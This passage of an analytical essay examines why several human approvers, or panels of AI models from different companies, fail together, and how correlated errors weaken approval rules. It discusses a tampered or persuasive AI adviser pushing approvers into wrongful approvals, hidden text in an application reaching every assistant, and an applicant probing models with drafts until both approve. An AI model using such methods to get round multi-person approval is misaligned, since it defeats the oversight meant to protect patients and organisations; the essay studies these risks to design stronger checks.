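The sⁿ calculation depends on approvers resisting independently, which can fail in several ways. Some arguments are better than others, and a good one works on most people. The approvers may all be tired at the end of the same quarter. They may also have learned to trust the adviser from the same long run of good advice.

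Suppose that half of all pushes use a strong argument that convinces each approver 90% of the time, and half use a weak one that works 20% of the time. Each approver still fails 55% of the time on average. But the joint failure probability is the average of 0.9ⁿ and 0.2ⁿ, or 0.37 for three approvers and 0.14 for twelve. To get below 0.001, the organisation would need 59 approvers. In the extreme case, where an argument convinces either everybody or nobody, the joint failure probability is 0.55 however many people sign.

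The same arithmetic applies if s is constant but unknown. An organisation that thinks s is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.2 should also put the risk with twelve approvers at 0.14. Using the average of 0.55 would give 0.0008, which is too low by a factor of more than 180. In general, the average of a probability's nth power is never less than the nth power of its average. Li and Hai (2026) use this inequality in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* to prove that shared errors always weaken a unanimous rule.

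A persuader may also have some control over whether the approvers fail together. *Information design for weighted voting* (Kerman and Tenev, 2024) studies a sender who gives each voter a private message and can correlate the messages. If all three approvers must consent and each gives way 55% of the time, the persuader's chance of success is 16.6% when they fail independently, but could rise to as much as 55% if they give way on the same occasions. If only two must consent, he does better when exactly two give way whenever any do, because a third consent adds nothing. He could then succeed up to 82.5% of the time (3 × 0.55 ÷ 2). He is unlikely to have that much control, but he could get part of the way there by trying one approver at a time and stopping once he has two votes.

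### The effective number of opinions

People often summarize n correlated opinions by their effective number, n_eff, which is the number of independent opinions that would carry as much information. The idea comes from survey sampling, where a pollster learns less from interviewing five members of one household than from interviewing five strangers.

To derive it, score each approver 1 for failing on a request and 0 for getting it right, and take the average score of all n approvers:

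1. The variance of one approver's score, which measures how much it varies from request to request, is p(1 − p).
2. Averaging n independent scores divides this by n, giving p(1 − p)/n.
3. If every pair has correlation ρ, the scores tend to rise and fall together, so less of the variation cancels out. The variance of the average becomes p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).
4. Find the number of independent approvers whose average would have the same variance, by setting this equal to p(1 − p)/n_eff.

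The result is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When n is large, the denominator is close to nρ, so n_eff approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. With ρ = 0.2, the ceiling is 5, and two approvers are worth 1.7 independent ones, five are worth 2.8, ten 3.6 and a hundred 4.8. Kohli's panel behaved much as the formula predicts. Five judges were worth about two independent ones and all nine were worth 2.2, with a ceiling of about 2.6.

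Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had similarly shown that, for estimates, a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. This is the right way to think about approvers if someone will average their answers. Suppose five approvers each estimate how many patients a file would identify, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. The average of their estimates is about as accurate as the average of 2.8 independent ones.

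An approval rule does not average anything, so putting n_eff into the formula for independent approvers gives the wrong probability that all of them fail. For five approvers with ρ = 0.2, this shortcut gives 0.1 to the power 2.8, or about 0.0017, which is too low under both the beta-binomial model (0.0030) and the common shock model (0.0217). For a hundred approvers, it gives about 0.000016. That is about 1,400 times lower than the common shock probability, which is still 0.0217, but about a hundred times higher than the beta-binomial probability.

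The shortcut can err in either direction because n_eff is calculated from pairs. The variance of an average depends only on how often two people fail together. Models with the same rate for pairs can still give very different rates for all five failing together.

The ceiling also holds only if every pair of approvers has the same correlation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of AI judges, derives the limit of 1/ρ and warns against treating it as a general bound for groups in which some pairs are more closely connected than others. An organisation with a hundred approvers who share an adviser gains almost nothing from adding another who uses the same adviser, but it could gain a good deal from one who works from different records, because she is not correlated with the others in the same way.

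### More approvers under the same threshold

Most of the calculations so far have required everyone to agree. But organisations that add approvers to cover absences usually leave the threshold unchanged. In the next table, the threshold stays at three as the team grows. The last column assumes that the adviser is pushing and that s = 0.55.

| Size of team | Independent | Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.2 | Common shock, ρ = 0.2 | Known push |
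|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0010 | 0.0112 | 0.0222 | 0.166 |
| 5 | 0.0086 | 0.0484 | 0.0262 | 0.593 |
| 7 | 0.0257 | 0.0894 | 0.0354 | 0.847 |
| 10 | 0.0702 | 0.1459 | 0.0609 | 0.973 |

Every column gets worse as the team grows. Under the beta-binomial model, a team of ten with a threshold of three approves more bad requests than a single approver, who would approve 0.1 of them. A pushed request almost always succeeds. The organisation would have to raise the threshold to eight to bring a team of ten back below the original three's figure of 0.166.

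Li and Hai give each voter a score for how ready that voter is to approve, made up of a part that all voters share and a part of the voter's own. A k-of-n rule lets a request through exactly when the k-th most willing voter would approve it. If the team grows while k stays the same, the k-th most willing voter will be at least as willing as before. Raising k helps with the individual parts of the scores, but no threshold affects the shared part. As the correlation between scores approaches 1, the result of every k-of-n rule approaches that of a single voter.

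Adding approvers under a majority rule can make failure more likely. Against a push with s = 0.55, a two-of-three rule fails 57% of the time and a three-of-five rule 59%, both slightly worse than a single approver. Eckhardt and Lee's programs had the same problem on inputs that most programmers got wrong. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, assume that AI reviewers all read the same faulty evidence, which misleads each of them 94% of the time. They calculate that a majority vote of three reviewers then approves the unsafe action 99% of the time, and a majority vote of seven 99.96% of the time.

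For a team of ten, the table unexpectedly shows the common shock letting through fewer bad requests than independence does, 0.0609 against 0.0702. Each approver fails on 100 requests in 1,000 in both cases, but under the common shock about 22 of those failures fall on the same requests for everyone. Each approver therefore has fewer failures on the other requests, so three unrelated mistakes are less likely to coincide there by chance.

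Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2009), in *Optimal Jury Design For Homogeneous Juries With Correlated Votes*, describe a similar reversal for juries whose members are equally competent and equally correlated. Positive correlation makes a correct verdict less likely if the verdict needs few votes and more likely if it needs many. The correct verdict on a bad request is refusal. Under a three-of-three rule, one refusal is enough to block the request, so correlation does harm. Correlation can help under a three-of-ten rule, where eight people must refuse. The point at which the effect reverses depends on the model, and in the beta-binomial model correlation still does harm at three of ten.

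Instead of using probabilities, He and Yu count how many separate faults it would take to mislead enough reviewers to authorise an action. If three of five reviewers rely on one data source and the rule needs three votes, the answer is one. They prove that adding reviewers can never raise this number while the threshold stays the same. Adding reviewers can easily lower it, though. Suppose two of the hospital's approvers use the shared adviser, a third does not, and all three must consent. Wrongly getting all three signatures then takes at least two faults, a misleading adviser and a separate mistake by the third approver. If the hospital adds a fourth approver who uses the adviser and still asks for three signatures, a misleading adviser is enough.

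The damage a new member does therefore depends on who joins. If three careful approvers each give way to a push 20% of the time, and all three must approve, they let through 0.8% of pushed requests. Suppose three colleagues then join who almost always follow the adviser and give way 90% of the time, while the threshold stays at three. A pushed request now goes ahead about 85% of the time, over a hundred times as often. The original three are as careful as before, but the new members can supply all three approvals without them.

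The approval threshold should depend on how harmful each kind of mistake is, because a stricter rule blocks more good requests. Li and Hai tested how much it helps to account for correlation when choosing the threshold. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 AI models on tasks such as checking claims and reviewing code. For each committee, they chose the threshold with the lowest estimated loss, given the weights assigned to wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. They estimated error rates on half the items and measured losses on the other half. On their scale, simple majority voting had a loss of 60.3. Choosing the threshold by estimated loss while assuming independence reduced this to 52.5, and including the measured correlations reduced it to 50.8.

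So most of the gain came from considering costs, although the correlations changed the choice of k in 41% of cases. The data covered accidental errors by AI models on test questions, and both halves came from the same tests, so past votes may be a poorer guide in practice.

An organisation that needs spare approvers for holidays can keep them without letting a persuader choose whom to approach. For each request, it can draw three of the six at random and require all three to consent. In the example with three careful and three compliant approvers, this reduces the chance that a pushed request goes ahead from 85% to about 13%. The draw has to take place after the request arrives, or the requester can wait for three approvers who suit him. A refused request also should not get a fresh draw, because five separate tries at 13% would give it about a 50% chance of approval.

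## Are AI models from different companies independent advisers?

An organisation could give each approver a different AI adviser. The hospital might buy the privacy lawyer a model from OpenAI, the head of research one from Anthropic and the security manager one from Google. This adds protection only to the extent that the models make mistakes on different requests, even if they appear to be independent sources of advice because competing companies train them separately.

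The best measurements of independence between models come from grading answers and labeling data, rather than from advising. Developers often use a panel of models for these tasks and want to know how many independent opinions it provides.

### How often models fail together

Kohli's panel of nine models from seven companies was worth about 2.2 independent judges. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had models from seven companies judge whether product descriptions supported claims such as that a laptop stand is silver. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) asked four small models to pick the true answer from a pair, on questions many people get wrong. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) asked models from seven companies whether pieces of code were correct.

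| Study | Models | Task | Average error correlation between companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and five others | Relation between two sentences | 0.39 |
| Scarinci and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large 3 and four others | Claims about products | 0.34 |
| Begin and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, GLM-4 9B | True or false answer | 0.40 |
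| Shu | GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.6 and four others | Correctness of code | 0.26 to 0.28 |

Suppose two approvers simply repeat their models' advice, and each model wrongly approves one bad request in ten. If the correlation between the models' errors is 0.26 to 0.40, both approvers approve 33 to 46 of every 1,000 bad requests. They would both approve 10 if the models were independent, and 100 if they shared a single model. Using two companies' models therefore removes more than half of the risk of relying on one, but leaves three to five times as much as independent models would.

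Most of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released successors. Shu queried the newest group, in July 2026, but several were the smaller, cheaper versions. Begin and colleagues used only small models, which a hospital would probably not choose as advisers.

The correlation doesn't seem to depend much on how someone asks the question. It barely changed when Kohli reworded the instructions or reversed the order of the possible answers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46 and slightly lowered the panel's accuracy.

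People appear to be more independent than the models. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to four to six independent ones, depending on the task, while the nine models are equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5. The comparison may favour the people somewhat, because the answers counted as right were those chosen by the majority of the same pool of annotators.

### Do the models make the same mistake?

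Two models can both get a question wrong and still give different answers. An approver who consulted both would see that they disagree and might look more closely. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

"Correlated Errors in Large Language Models" compared the recorded answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

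Two models can easily pick the same wrong answer more often than random picking would predict, because test writers include wrong answers that look plausible. The answer key may also be wrong, in which case two models could both be right and still be counted as making the same mistake.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies, and suggest that newer models may be converging. This finding is harder to interpret because faulty questions make up a growing share of models' apparent errors as the models improve. In contest programming, Nogueira and colleagues found the reverse, with stronger models' failures overlapping less with those of other models. The evidence does not settle whether better advisers will be more or less independent.

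Recent models still share mistakes. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested fifteen models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority vote of all fifteen was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. If an approver asks a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong will always agree, because there is only one wrong answer.

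### A correlation of 0.77

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a much higher figure. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events, using questions from the forecasting website Metaculus that already had answers. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like one oracle with some noise.

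The models may have seen some of the outcomes during training, but removing 154 questions where this looked likely left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

A bigger problem is that this way of measuring error gives a high correlation even between forecasters who have nothing in common, because both errors contain the same outcome. Suppose two people each pick a random probability between 0 and 1 for every question, and half of the events happen. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each person's forecast has a variance of 1/12. The correlation between their errors is the shared part of the variance divided by the total, which is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12), or 0.75.

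So we can infer little from the 0.77 correlation about how much the models have in common. Spiro contrasts it with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier work found between human forecasters, but that comparison is fair only if those figures were calculated from the same kind of error. Each model's average bias is better evidence of a shared tendency. All three overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points.

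### Copies, siblings and relatives

Approvers who all use the same model make more correlated errors than approvers who use models from different companies. Begin and colleagues had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet against each other on which of two answers was true. The correlation between the copies' errors was about 0.70, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy working alone (70.2%), and forty copies did no better than five.

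In that experiment, every copy got the same question. When approvers ask in their own words, the situation is probably closer to Scarinci and colleagues' study, which tested each model as a judge under three different sets of instructions. The correlation between one model's errors under different instructions was 0.53, compared with 0.34 between the errors of different companies' models. With three judges, models from three companies gave 91.8% accuracy, and one model with three sets of instructions gave 89.9%.

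Whether two models come from the same company is a poor guide to how independent they are. In Kohli's panel, the two OpenAI models had a correlation of about 0.44, as did the two Meta models, only slightly above the 0.39 between models from different companies. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.59), and Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 (0.56). Keeping only the most accurate judge from each company left seven judges worth 1.9 independent ones, fewer than the original nine were worth. The best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

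Two same-company pairs are too few to establish much, but Kim and colleagues had thousands. In their larger set, sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. Unrelated models already agreed about 40% of the time, so shared lineage explains only a small part of the agreement.

Some pairs of models give the same wrong answer almost every time both are wrong. Two Meta models, one of them built by adding vision to the other's family, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X, from the company Writer, did so on 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. If a hospital had given these two models to different approvers, it would have had two suppliers, but when both models were wrong, the approvers would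 almost always have received the same wrong advice.

How closely two models are related also matters when one checks the other's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the same company, but an approver who uses one company's assistant to check an application written with another's would probably still face some of this problem.

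### Why would separately trained models err together?

Spiro lists three possible reasons. Companies train their models on much of the same public internet. They also adjust the models using human feedback, which may lead the models to favour similar kinds of answers. And the models share the same basic design, the transformer. A fourth possibility is that developers train one model on another's outputs, so it picks up mistakes along with skills.

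Models could also fail together because some questions are hard, as with Eckhardt and Lee's hard inputs. Kohli tested this by grouping items by how much human annotators disagreed about them, then shuffling each model's errors within each group. If the models had failed together only because people also found those items hard, shuffling would have left the correlation about the same. Instead, it fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

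This does not rule out difficulty of another kind, since models may find different things hard than people do. But the models shared at least one kind of error. On the items that all nine got wrong, about half of the errors were cases of calling two sentences contradictory when people had not. Only about one item in six was a real contradiction.

Begin and colleagues tested human feedback more directly by comparing versions of the same model from before and after preference optimisation. In this stage, developers give a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the one that a person or another model preferred. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion version. It rose more in a model from Princeton, from 0.18 to 0.64, but that model's earlier version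 was right only 54% of the time on questions with two options, so its errors were close to random.

This is good evidence about copies of one model. If a model has a 70% chance of being right on every question, two copies fail independently. If it always gets the same 70% of questions right, two copies always fail together. Preference optimisation moves a model from the first case towards the second by making it give its favourite answer more consistently. Other ways of making its answers less random have the same effect. When Begin and colleagues turned down the setting that controls randomness, the correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.85.

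To show that training on feedback makes OpenAI's model more like Google's, researchers would have to measure the correlation between the two companies' models before and after each went through this training. Begin and colleagues suggest that the correlation of 0.40 between different models probably reflects knowledge that all of them share.

None of these experiments compares a model with another trained on its outputs, so they don't measure how much such training contributes to the overlap. The Google and Writer models look like near-copies from the outside, but the experiments don't show how they came to be so similar. If most of the overlap comes from training data that the whole industry uses, buying from another supplier will not remove it.

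### Fewer warnings from disagreement

An approver who consults two models gets a warning when they disagree. Correlation makes that warning less common exactly when she needs it. Let p be the chance that each model is wrong on a yes-or-no question and ρ the correlation between their errors. If the first model is wrong, the chance that the second contradicts it is

(1 − p) × (1 − ρ)

If each model is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a second model would catch 90% of the first model's mistakes. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, it would catch 55%.

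Agreement between the two models is also less reassuring when their errors are correlated. When they agree, they are wrong 1.2% of the time if their errors are independent, but 5.1% of the time if the correlation is 0.39. One model alone gives her bad advice 10% of the time, so with that correlation the second model's agreement only halves her risk, though she may think it has almost removed it.

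Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, studied the same problem with larger panels. Under Condorcet's 1785 theorem, if advisers are independent and each is right more often than wrong, their majority becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. The study took the position of the user, who can see whether the advisers are split but not which side is right. It counted a panel as split if at least two advisers were on each side.

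If advisers err independently, splits are normal and do not mean that the majority is wrong. With twenty advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, but the panel splits, with at least two advisers dissenting, on 61% of questions. If each adviser is less than 80% accurate, splits become more common than correct majorities once there are enough advisers. Each added adviser multiplies the chance of a near-unanimous panel by roughly r, the accuracy of one adviser, and the chance of a wrong majority by roughly √(4r(1 − r)). These factors are equal at r = 0.8, and below that, the chance of near-unanimity shrinks faster than the chance of a wrong majority.

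Correlated advisers split less often. Sasahara and colleagues simulated fourteen advisers who were each right 70% of the time. The advisers split on 95% of questions when they were independent, 82.5% with moderate correlation, and 63% with stronger correlation. Across the same three cases, the chance that all fourteen were wrong, which the user would see as perfect agreement, rose from one in 20 million to one in 2,000 to one in 66.

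The simulation's two settings, 0.2 and 0.5, are correlations between the hidden scores that determine whether each adviser is right. The resulting correlations between the advisers' errors are about 0.12 and 0.32, mostly lower than those measured between different companies' models. The loss of warnings could therefore be larger in practice, though the simulation assumes equally accurate advisers and yes-or-no questions.

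In panels of more than two advisers, positively correlated errors don't always make ties less common. Sasahara and colleagues give the example of four advisers who are all right on 50% of questions, split two against two on 40% and all wrong on 10%. Their errors have a correlation of 0.37, yet they tie more often than independent advisers of the same accuracy, who would tie on 26% of questions.

How reliable a unanimous answer is depends on the task. In Kohli's data, all nine models gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9%. On another 22 items, all nine were wrong but split between the two wrong answers, so a user would have seen a conflict. Scarinci and colleagues asked an expert to check 100 product claims on which all 21 of their judges agreed, and the expert overturned none. That result is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%, which is still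 well below 9%.

The difference may exist partly because it is usually clear whether a text mentions a silver finish, while the relation between two sentences is often debatable. Deciding whether a patient file is safe to release seems closer to judging that relation.

### Where an independent check helps

Two panels with similar correlations between judges can differ in how much they improve on their best judge. Scarinci and colleagues' 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, only slightly more than Kohli's nine judges were. But their majority was right 95.2% of the time, three percentage points better than the best single judge. Kohli's panel was about level with its best judge on one test and clearly worse on the other three. Scarinci and colleagues may understate the correlation, because they accepted most of the reference labels without human review when the panel's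 majority agreed with the labels, so a mistake shared by most of the judges could count as correct.

Correlation also does less harm when there are many ways to be wrong. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that in open-ended problems, wrong answers may differ from each other while right ones match. The right answer can then be the most common one even if fewer than half of the attempts reach it. This analysis concerns repeated attempts by one model, but it suggests that approvers could ask open-ended questions. Two models that are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a file is safe, will agree. If the approver instead asks which columns could identify a patient, the models may give different incomplete lists, which she can compare.

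Shu argues that averages such as the effective number of judges can also hide where an independent signal helps. Shu had seven AI judges vote on 3,241 programs written by other models, then replaced one randomly chosen judge with the result of running about a fifth of each program's tests. The effective number of judges did not measurably change, but the panel's accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points.

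Replacing one vote can change a majority only if the margin is one, so the whole gain came from the 16% of programs on which the vote had been four to three. Accuracy on those programs rose by 11 points.

The tests were more accurate than the panel, at 87.6% compared with 82.4%, and would have done better alone than as one vote among seven. Shu does not claim that they helped because they were independent. On these programs, their errors were about as correlated with the judges' errors as the judges' errors were with each other. When Shu simulated signals that were equally accurate but failed at random, they helped more than the real tests, by 14.6 points on the close votes. This suggests that independence would have made the tests more helpful.

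Whether an independent approver can block a bad request depends on the approval rule. If all three hospital approvers must consent, her refusal blocks the request even when the other two are fooled. Under a three-of-five rule, her refusal matters only if exactly two of the other four approve. If all four follow the same bad advice, they outvote her.

Shu shows that running the tests only after close votes saves effort and gives the same result as running them every time. For approvals, this shortcut would miss the most dangerous requests, because advice that fools every approver produces a unanimous vote. Even in Shu's experiment, 370 of the panel's 569 errors were on votes that were not close.

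### Accidents and deliberate deception

The figures for different companies' models all come from models that were trying to answer correctly, so they measure how often accidental mistakes coincide. They do not show that two companies' models would push the same deception, and they can overstate the danger when only one of the models is trying to mislead.

Begin and colleagues come closest to testing this. They instructed some copies of Llama 3.1 8B to bet against the truth. The errors of these hostile copies had a correlation of −0.33 with those of honest copies, so the honest copies tended to be right where the hostile ones were wrong. The correlation between errors was 0.34 among hostile copies and 0.70 among honest ones. A small model following open instructions is quite different from a large model with a hidden goal, but the result illustrates why an honest second adviser is a better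 check on a hostile one than the correlation between honest advisers would suggest.

Suppose someone tampers with the lawyer's assistant so that it pushes her to release the patient file, and she approves the release 55% of the time. If the security manager uses the same assistant, both approve 30% of the time. If he instead uses another company's untampered model and wrongly approves 10% of bad requests, both approve 5.5% of the time.

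This advantage holds only if the attacker reaches just one model. Hidden text in the application would reach every assistant that reads it. The error correlations do not measure how often the same text would work on two companies' models, or how likely two models are to acquire the same harmful goal in training.

A dishonest applicant who can test drafts on the models beforehand can exploit correlated errors, even if the correlation is accidental. If each model wrongly approves 10% of bad requests and their errors have a correlation of 0.39, both wrongly approve 4.5%. If the result for each draft didn't depend on earlier ones, he would need about 22 drafts on average to find one that both approve, compared with 100 if the models' errors were independent.

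## Do people who consult the same AI make the same mistakes?

An approver can reject a bad recommendation, so correlated models do harm only if people follow their advice. One adviser can lead several approvers into the same wrongful approval only if its advice changes people's decisions, does so even when it is wrong, and affects several people on the same request. Researchers have good evidence that AI systems change minds, some evidence that people follow wrong advice, and much less evidence about whether several people make the same mistake together.

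### How far a conversation moves people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

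In the first experiment, the AI persuaders raised agreement by about 13 points more than the neutral chat did. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8 points, although they had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. After coaching against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters reached just under 10 points. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader.

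The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12. Conditions with more claims had larger effects, and inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones. People were also poor at noticing inaccuracy, as the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their feeling that the other side had made things up. An approver with ten requests to review is unlikely to check 37 claims about each.

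The fourth experiment measured what people did after a conversation, when they could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Most of the difference between the AI and the fundraisers came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and this figure is more relevant to approvals, which are yes or no.

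*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured petition signatures as well as opinions. People who talked to a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Across fifteen combinations of model and conversation type, those that changed opinions the most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. A 13-point shift in opinion therefore can't be converted into a probability that an approver will sign.

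### How much is this like an approval?

People lose nothing by signing a petition and won't be asked to justify it. An approver has a duty to refuse bad requests and may lose her job over a wrongful approval. She may also have records to check, while people in the persuasion experiments had only the conversation. These differences suggest that approvers would be harder to persuade.

Other differences suggest the opposite. The people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments talked to an unfamiliar AI about topics on which many already had opinions. An approver chooses to consult her assistant, often after months of good advice from it, and may have no opinion of her own about whether a file is safe to release.

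The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's 13-point effect had shrunk to about 2 points. Fading gives little protection when an approval closes within 24 hours, but it might help an auditor who asks the same approver to review the request again months later.

To estimate how often people make mistakes by following an adviser, researchers need questions with known answers, because changing one's mind about a policy is not in itself a mistake.

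### When the advice is wrong

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets containing over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The participants included dermatologists deciding whether a skin lesion was cancerous and members of the public trying to spot deepfake videos or predict whether an offender would be rearrested. The AI advisers were right 77% of the time.

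People kept a correct answer 80% of the time after the AI contradicted it, and switched from a wrong answer only 34% of the time when the AI was right. On average, advice made people more accurate, because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong.

Berger and colleagues compared giving people an AI's advice with keeping the judgments separate. In the separate approach, a person and the AI each judge the case alone, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers simulated this by recombining answers that people had given without advice. In all ten datasets, the separate approach was more accurate than giving people the advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

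On the cases the AI got wrong, however, keeping the judgments separate did about 12 points worse than giving advice. Keeping them separate amounts to a majority vote among the AI and two people, so the AI's wrong answer wins if either person agrees with it. When the first person disagreed with a wrong AI, the second person agreed with the AI 53% of the time.

Those second people had never seen the AI's answer, so it could not have influenced them. They made the same mistake because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too, just as some inputs were hard for all of Eckhardt and Lee's programmers. If two approvers use the same assistant and both approve a bad request, they might have done so without its advice. Only a comparison with unaided people can show how many shared mistakes the adviser causes.

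### One, three and five advisers

People gave up correct answers much more readily in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026). In the main experiment, 260 crowd workers judged 50 cases each. Depending on the group, they predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. They answered alone, saw predictions from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. The AIs were small statistical models, each right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

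The table shows how often people abandoned a correct first answer when the AI, or the majority of three AIs, was wrong.

| Wrong advice from | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 51% | 27% | 44% |
| Two of three AIs | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| All three AIs | 79% | 58% | 68% |

A single dissenting AI made a large difference. One participant wrote that when the AIs formed a majority, "I felt I had to go along."

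It was reasonable for participants to follow a unanimous panel. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, they all agree on the right answer 34.3% of the time and on the wrong one 2.7% of the time. A unanimous answer is then right 93% of the time, while the participants were right only 64% of the time on their own. Real AI models tend to make the same mistakes, so they agree on a wrong answer more often than 2.7% of the time. If an organisation gave each approver three assistants to correct each other, the errors that remained might be more convincing.

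People's final answers were more accurate with three AIs than with one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, they were right 73.7% of the time with three AIs and 70.6% with one. Five AIs gave no further improvement, and people gained nothing measurable from advice when five AIs split three to two. This is expected, because a narrow split contains little information. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that when fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time split eight to six, the majority is right 84.5% of the time, compared with 93.8% over all votes. By the same reasoning, opposing votes cancel, so a three-to-two split among such advisers is only as informative as a single vote, and the majority is right 70% of the time.

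Advice also made people in most groups more confident, regardless of the number of AIs. An approver who becomes more confident in a wrong answer has less reason to mention doubts to a colleague.

A single wrong AI changed many more correct answers here than in Berger and colleagues' datasets. One likely reason is that Tsuchiya and Baba chose tasks that people found hard, so participants had little reason to trust themselves. Participants were most likely to stick with their own answers when predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, and the researchers had reminded that group of the task's real-world importance. This might mean that people who take a decision seriously are more likely to do so, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and each group had only about 30 people.

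These results suggest roughly how often a wrong adviser could win over someone who would otherwise have refused. The figure is 20% in Berger and colleagues' data, 27% to 51% with one AI in Tsuchiya and Baba's, and 58% to 79% with three AIs in agreement. If three such people gave way independently, all three would give way about 1% of the time at the lowest rate and 49% at the highest. The range is too wide for an organisation to use any single figure as its susceptibility. The rates also leave out people who would have made the mistake without any advice, and they come from advisers that were wrong by accident and were not trying to persuade.

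Tsuchiya and Baba randomly selected AIs separately for each participant. Their experiment therefore measures how individuals respond to wrong advice and cannot show whether a shared adviser causes different people to make mistakes on the same cases.

### Do people's answers become more alike?

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues studied this question before chatbots were common, in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (2021). They combined a mathematical model, experiments in which people received AI advice, and a simulation that used the participants' answers to estimate how groups would perform.

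People who received AI advice became more accurate individually, but their answers converged. They lost some of what Fügener and colleagues call "unique human knowledge", meaning things people know that the AI does not. In the simulation, groups of advised people did far worse than groups of unaided people.

AI advice can make each person more accurate but the group less accurate. Suppose, using invented figures, that each person alone is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and that an AI is right 80% of the time. With advice, each person follows the AI half the time and otherwise uses their own judgment.

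1. An advised person is right 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 75% of the time, which is better than 70%.
2. When the AI is right, each advised person is right 85% of the time, and a majority of eleven people is almost always right.
3. When the AI is wrong, each advised person is right only 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of the time, and a majority of eleven is right about 15% of the time.
4. Overall, the majority of eleven advised people is right about 83% of the time. Eleven unaided people would reach 92%.

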